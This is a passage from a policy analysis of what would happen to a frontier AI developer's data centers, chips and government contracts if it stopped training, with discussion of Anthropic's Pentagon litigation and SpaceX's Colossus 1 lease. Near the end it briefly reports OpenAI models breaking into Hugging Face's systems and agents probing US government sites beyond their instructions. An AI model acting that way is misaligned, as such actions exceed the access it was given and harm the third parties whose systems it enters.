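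Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal, which supports Katsas on one point. But the dispute had been in the news for weeks by then, and the Pentagon had accepted similar restrictions on Claude without treating them as a danger. The two judges were also considering different measures. A dispute over a military contract can explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but it is a much weaker explanation for making the Treasury stop or barring military suppliers from using Claude for unrelated work.

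On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, contractors cannot use Claude on Pentagon work.

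### What Anthropic kept

The measures in Lin's ruling concerned the use of Anthropic's products and other companies' dealings with it. None of them took away a data center site, a permit or a power supply. The Indiana data center that Anthropic uses was still running in November.

Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power and also work for the military. Read literally, Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic would have made each of them choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The government later admitted that Hegseth had no legal basis for the ban and stopped defending it. For a developer that rents its computing power, pressure on its suppliers could do far more damage than losing a government contract.

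The government also kept working with Anthropic in other ways. In April, Anthropic briefed several agencies on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity capabilities, and Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited by Lin, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos. Wilkinson reported that Anthropic took part in the October pledge to the Genesis consortium, which shows that the Energy Department still accepted it as a partner, though some laboratories may not have gone back to using Claude.

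It isn't clear how many contracts Anthropic lost for good. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with the company. But government lawyers told Lin that the government had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. She attributed that to her own temporary order, so it is weak evidence that the government chose not to terminate them.

### Who took the work

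Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI. This is the clearest case so far of government business moving from one frontier developer to another after a dispute over safety. OpenAI must have been negotiating before the announcement, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. Moving the work took longer, since the Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

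Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language, which suggests that OpenAI accepted some version of it. OpenAI may also have obtained safeguards. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei dismissed a reported "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater." Lin did not describe the deal's other terms.

A private company with a multimillion-dollar annual contract with Anthropic also switched to a competing model for a project it was doing for the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars," though it made that estimate for a lawsuit in which it had reason to stress the harm.

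The Pentagon agreement alone would not buy a rival much training capacity. It was worth at most $100 million a year, enough to pay the rent on about 40 megawatts at the Ohio campus's prices, not including the cost of chips. If $2 billion of yearly revenue had moved to a single rival, it could have paid the rent on about 800 megawatts. Most of that $2 billion would have come from private customers who feared the government or had to obey Hegseth's ban, rather than from federal agencies choosing another model.

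### The legal limits on withdrawing support

The Supreme Court held in 1996 that the First Amendment protects government contractors, in a case about a trash hauler who had criticized his county's commissioners. When the government acts as a customer, courts apply a test that is more lenient toward the government, weighing the contractor's right to speak against the government's interest in running its services. Lin thought this test did not apply to a ban on all federal work and a boycott by private companies, but she found that the government would have failed it anyway.

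The related doctrine of unconstitutional conditions limits what the government can demand in return for a benefit. The government can set terms for the program it is funding, but it can't use the money to control what the recipient says outside that program. For example, the Energy Department could probably require a Genesis partner to supply an up-to-date model for laboratory work, but it could not require the company to stop arguing in public for a pause in AI development.

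Officials also cannot get around these rules by pressuring other companies. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused a New York financial regulator of pressuring insurers to cut ties with the group because it supported gun rights. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. The same rule would apply if an official threatened a developer's landlord, lender or utility to punish the developer for its views.

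Apart from speech protections, the Administrative Procedure Act lets a court set aside an agency's final decision if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave a false reason. Lin relied on this law in ruling against the first designation. She also found that officials should have told Anthropic about their evidence and let it respond before barring it from federal work.

These protections are weakest when an agency delays. Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims against five agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, because the company had not shown that those agencies' actions were final decisions. An official who let lease talks with a developer drag on might never make a decision that a court could review.

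Lawsuits also take time. Anthropic waited four weeks for Lin's temporary order and six months for her main ruling. Neither wait was too long for a software supplier whose customers could switch back. But if a developer lost a lease or a grid connection and a rival took it over for 15 years, a court might award money but be unable to restore the site.

### Would a halt in training count as speech?

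A developer's announcement that it was stopping training, and its stated reasons, would be protected speech, but its decision to leave its chips idle or use them for something else probably would not be. The closest Supreme Court case is *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which law schools had restricted military recruiters to protest the military's policy on gay service members. The court found that an observer could not tell why recruiters were absent unless the school explained it, so keeping them away was not itself speech. Congress could therefore withhold federal money from universities that did it. Similarly, an observer might not be able to tell whether a company had stopped releasing better models because it was worried about safety, short of money or stuck on a technical problem.

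The September ruling supports the same conclusion. If officials ended a partnership because the developer no longer offered a competitive model, they could say they were responding to its products rather than its opinions. That defense would be weaker if they had publicly attacked the developer's views on AI risk, or had kept working with another company whose models were no better. The developer would probably need such evidence to show that the stated reason was false.

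Anthropic's dispute is only a partial guide, because the company limited what the Pentagon could do with its models and kept building new ones. A developer that stopped training could still let the government use its existing models for any lawful purpose. It would then not be seeking anything officials could call a veto over military operations, which was their main complaint against Anthropic. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the appeal, made a similar distinction, arguing that a company may decline the government's business but may not become part of military systems while keeping a private veto.

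In another respect, a developer that stopped training could be worse off than Anthropic, because it would have no new model to offer. Officials were discussing Mythos with Anthropic within two months of banning the company, which suggests that they wanted the model badly enough to talk to the company despite the dispute.

The appeals ruling could also encourage officials to treat more kinds of refusal as security risks. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, warns that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If a developer declined a Pentagon request to train a stronger model, officials might try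 the same reasoning, but they would still have to explain how failing to build a model amounts to sabotaging or manipulating one.

### Could the government make a developer keep going?

Instead of cutting off a developer, the government might try to compel it to supply its models. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth warned Anthropic that the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. He chose the supply-chain designation instead. Lin noted that the two threats contradicted each other, since using the act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security.

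The Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept defense orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. A company that willfully refuses can face criminal penalties. If a developer stopped training but kept selling its models, officials could plausibly order it to keep supplying those models. It is less clear that they could make it drop its terms of use, because the rules let a supplier reject an order from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale.

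Forcing a developer to train a new model would be even harder. The same rules let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, which arguably includes a model that nobody has trained. The developer could also argue that an order to train a model would be compelled speech, because training involves choices about the content of its output. Courts have not settled that question. The government also could not stop the company's researchers from quitting.

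A less familiar power in the act, more directly relevant to redirection, lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defense, which could in principle include chips or data center space. A president might claim that this allows the government to assign a paused developer's unused capacity to a rival doing defense work. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the military can't otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting civilian supply. There is no public record of a president using this power to move computing from one AI developer to another, and Hegseth is not known to have threatened its use.

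## Where would a developer's computing capacity go if it stopped training?

Computing capacity can pass from one AI developer to another without government help. In May 2026 SpaceX rented a whole data center in Memphis, Colossus 1, to Anthropic, even though SpaceX's own AI business competes with Anthropic. Under the deal, Anthropic was to get more than 220,000 chips within a month. A developer that stopped training could pass on its spare capacity just as quickly. If it instead kept the chips to serve customers, its rivals would gain much less.

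### How much capacity a halt would free

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that inference takes about a third of the power used for AI. If that share applied to a developer with 3 gigawatts, stopping training would free at most 2 gigawatts.

The share that goes to inference may have grown since. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, while the company had planned for tenfold. If inference took half of the developer's 3 gigawatts, stopping training would free at most 1.5 gigawatts.

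Safety work would use some of the remaining capacity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models during training and testing takes extra computing equal to about 20% of the inference being monitored, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). A developer that monitored a gigawatt of inference this closely would need another 200 megawatts.

### Capacity in use, capacity on order and future bids

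A large developer is running chips, has contracts for unfinished data centers, and expects to bid for more sites and power in later years. A halt in training could redirect all three kinds of capacity, but different companies would decide where each went, and rivals would wait much longer to use some than others.

| Capacity | Who decides where it goes | What could trigger a transfer | How soon a rival could use it |
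|---|---|---|---|
| In use | The developer, if it owns the chips or may sublet them; otherwise its landlord or cloud provider | A sublease, a canceled contract or missed payments | Weeks to months |
| Contracted but unbuilt | The site developer or cloud provider, with its lenders and guarantors | A canceled contract, a default or a missing guarantee | When the site is finished, often years later |
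| Future bids | Whoever is selling land, power or chips | The developer stops bidding | Usually years later, though a rival could sign at once |

Contracts for future capacity can be very large. Documents from Anthropic's stock market listing showed that it planned to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over ten years, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese article based on Reuters reporting. The money will go to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. If Anthropic stopped training, it would still owe whatever part of this it could not cancel, so it would have a strong reason to find another use for the capacity.

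Some of these suppliers are also competitors. If Anthropic gave up capacity at Google, for example, Google could use it to train its own models without looking for a tenant. Similarly, after OpenAI decided not to expand at Abilene, its competitor Microsoft teamed up with the site developer on a project next door.

Capacity that the developer would have bid for later is harder to trace, because the developer has nothing to transfer and the next company in a utility's queue might have nothing to do with AI.

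### How Colossus 1 went to a rival

According to SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), Elon Musk's AI company had trained Grok 4 at Colossus 1, but by May 2026 it belonged to SpaceX and was training Grok 5 at a newer site, Colossus 2. In *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had also struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers because of delays on the links and mismatched chips.

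Anthropic was so short of computing power that it was limiting how much customers could use Claude. On May 6, three months after Musk called the company "evil," Anthropic announced that it would take all of Colossus 1, which it described as more than 300 megawatts. Epoch AI puts the site at 340 megawatts, estimates that it cost $12.9 billion, and assumes that Anthropic was using it by June 1.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. The deal described in SpaceX's final prospectus covered about 325,000 chips at both Colossus sites (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic and SpaceX*, 2026). After the first three months, either company could cancel on 90 days' notice.

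Colossus 1 has about two-thirds of those chips, and few owners would leave a site like it idle. If it earned two-thirds of the rent, or roughly $850 million a month, SpaceX would recover the construction cost, as estimated by Epoch AI, in about 15 months, before paying for power and staff. If the chips at Colossus 2 are newer and rent for more, Colossus 1 would earn a smaller share and take longer to recover its cost.

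Musk said the contract's short term was SpaceX's idea. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, quotes him as saying that "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back." The published terms do not seem to give SpaceX a special right to reclaim the site, but it could do so by giving notice, like any other party to the contract. SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for SpaceX's own models.

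The deal has grown so far. In October, Anthropic disclosed that it had agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion in total, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once it had all the capacity, which it expected in December. Neither company can give notice before January 2027 under one agreement or March 2027 under the other. Google also rents from SpaceX, for $920 million a month, and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026). *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money from these two customers while Musk sidelines some of its own AI projects.

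There is no public record of a government agency approving the Colossus 1 deal. The SEC's staff asked SpaceX only whether it should have filed the contracts for investors to read. Defense Secretary Hegseth's ban on business between military contractors and Anthropic was the official act most likely to stop the deal, since SpaceX launches satellites for the Pentagon, but Judge Lin had blocked the ban in March.

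Public authorities could still affect the sites through their power supply. According to 钛媒体's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险*, plaintiffs asked a court in July to shut down gas turbines at Colossus 2 that allegedly lacked required permits, and a shutdown could have put part of Anthropic's contract at risk.

Colossus 1 is good evidence that a rival can take over a data center quickly, but weaker evidence of what a developer would do after it stopped training, because SpaceX was still training models and had moved that work to a better site. A company that stopped because it feared the AI race might be much less willing to rent its chips to a competitor.

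### What the developer could do with its chips

The developer could **use its training chips for inference**, which is the simplest choice and the one that helps rivals least. Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity* quotes Anthropic's announcement that it planned to use Colossus 1 to improve service for paying subscribers. A developer with that many customers waiting could put its training chips to work almost immediately. It could also raise usage limits or cut prices, and might win customers from rivals.

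The difficulty is finding enough customers. If a developer already used 1 gigawatt for inference and added 2 gigawatts from training and experiments, it would triple its capacity to serve them. Filling that capacity would take about 19 months if demand doubled every year. Demand would probably grow more slowly once competitors had better models, and the developer would be paying for idle chips until demand caught up.

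The developer could sublet its spare chips to earn back some of its costs, if its own lease allowed that. A short sublease would make it easier to resume training. With terms like SpaceX's, the developer could have its chips back about three months after giving notice, whereas it might wait years for a new site.

But the tenants willing to pay most would probably be other frontier developers. The developer could turn them away and accept less rent from, say, drug companies or universities. It could also let a rival use the chips only for inference, but that would do little to limit the rival's training, because the rival could move its existing inference there and free its own chips for training.

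A developer that could neither use nor sublet its computing capacity might cancel the contracts it could and eventually default on the rest. If Anthropic canceled its SpaceX agreements at the first opportunity, SpaceX would get the chips back between about April and June 2027 and could use them for Grok or rent them to another developer. After a default, landlords, lenders and guarantors would decide what to do with the capacity. Nvidia would make that decision for much of OpenAI's Ohio campus.

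Anthropic could put off giving up capacity for some time. It raised $81 billion when it went public in November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That would cover its payments to SpaceX alone for about 26 months. OpenAI is less able to wait. It had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures that 刘 attributes to OpenAI's investors. Training less would save it some money, but if investors stopped funding it, it might have to give up capacity quickly.

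A developer planning to pause for a few months would probably keep nearly all its chips. The longer it stopped, the more likely it would be to sublet them or give up its contracts for them.

### How much time would rivals gain?

An illustrative example gives a sense of scale. Suppose a developer's rivals have 16 gigawatts between them and take over 2 gigawatts from it. Their capacity rises by 12.5%, to 18 gigawatts. They were growing anyway, so they would have reached 18 gigawatts later without the halt. The time they save, in years, is

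ln(1.125) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If their capacity doubles every year, this is 0.118 ÷ 0.693, or 0.17 years, which is 62 days. The last column of the table assumes that the developer keeps half of the freed capacity for inference and safety work.

| Rivals' yearly growth | Time saved with 2 extra gigawatts | Time saved with 1 extra gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 62 days | 32 days |
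| 2.2-fold | 55 days | 28 days |
| 3-fold | 39 days | 20 days |

The middle row uses Epoch AI's figure for growth in the power used to train AI models, which is only a rough substitute for growth in rivals' total capacity. Newer chips also do more arithmetic with the same power. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, as Epoch AI found for the leading chips, computing capacity grows about 3.1-fold, which is closer to the bottom row.

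The extra capacity helps rivals less if they are already growing quickly. The gain also shrinks over time, because 2 gigawatts becomes a smaller share of their capacity as they expand. If their capacity grows 2.2-fold annually, rivals would have about 35 gigawatts a year later without the halt, and the extra 2 gigawatts would put them only 26 days ahead.

Future bids could more than make up for that. A developer with 3 gigawatts that had also been growing 2.2-fold would have added 3.6 gigawatts that year. If its rivals also got all of that power, they would be 68 days ahead instead of 26. This is close to the most they could gain, and they would probably gain less, because some of the power would go to other users and suppliers might build less for a smaller market.

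The effect also depends on how many rivals share the capacity. If one rival with 4 gigawatts took all 2 gigawatts, its capacity would rise by half. At 2.2-fold annual growth, that would put it about six months ahead of its own schedule. ABC News reported Amodei's view that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so such a transfer could change which of them leads.

These figures don't measure how much sooner rivals would have better models. Developers also need ideas, data and people, and some of their work doesn't depend on the largest training runs. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that delaying Anthropic's next pretraining run (the first and usually longest stage of training) by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low.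 Anthropic is continuing its other research during the delay. A rival that gained two months of computing capacity might likewise gain much less than two months of progress.

### What the estimate leaves out

The example assumes that each gigawatt comes with chips. That is true of capacity in use, but a rival that took over an unfinished site would have to buy its own chips. If chips were scarcer than power, the site might not help the rival much. A developer that stopped training would also order fewer chips, which could help rivals even if they never took over any of its buildings.

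Some chips would be less useful to a rival than others, as SpaceX's trouble with Colossus 1 suggests. But developers seem willing to work around such problems when they are short of capacity. Google, for example, trains its models on its own chips but also rents computing power from SpaceX.

Researchers might leave for companies that were still training. Their knowledge of how to build better models could be worth more to a rival than 2 gigawatts of computing capacity. A developer might keep many of them by giving them safety work. Anthropic has moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects in areas such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei writes that many of the company's recruits joined because of its responsible practices, though he has an interest in saying so.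 Ambitious researchers would also be harder to keep through a halt with no end date than through a six-week delay.

Investors could also move their money to rivals. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on November 30, the day it announced that it was postponing a training run, but one day's trading in a stock that had been public for less than two weeks is weak evidence. Investors might react very differently if the company gave up building better models.

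A halt could also make investors more cautious about the whole industry. If a leading developer said that its next model was too dangerous to build, investors might expect new regulation or doubt that other companies could sell similar models. Suppose this cut the growth of rivals' capacity from 2.2-fold a year to 2-fold. Leaving aside the developer's future bids for capacity, rivals would have less after about 15 months than if the halt had not happened, even if they had acquired 2 gigawatts from the developer. Nobody knows whether a halt would have an effect this large, but a fairly small change in investment could matter more than who gets the existing chips.

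### Has any frontier developer stopped training?

OpenAI has paused some of its training and Anthropic has postponed a training run, but no frontier developer has publicly and permanently stopped training more capable models.

OpenAI's first pause followed a July incident in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that smaller training runs continued while the largest planned run stayed on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that some resources went to safety work instead.

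In late September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, after finding that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards.

Anthropic has delayed the start of pretraining from November to January, or later if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. It also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help build more capable ones, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

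No official is known to have withdrawn land, power or a permit in response to these events. Around the time of OpenAI's second pause, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes," but he was talking about AI policy and China, and OpenAI's president joined him at the White House a few days later. This is consistent with Sacks's view that other companies would replace a frontier developer that failed. Some of the political pressure was to slow down. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action before OpenAI announced its August slowdown.

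OpenAI's business partners did not leave either. OpenAI signed the lease for its 8-gigawatt campus in Ohio on August 17, one day before it announced that its largest planned training run was on hold. SB Energy and Nvidia were committing to a campus that won't be finished until 2032, so a pause of a few weeks gave them little reason to look for another tenant.
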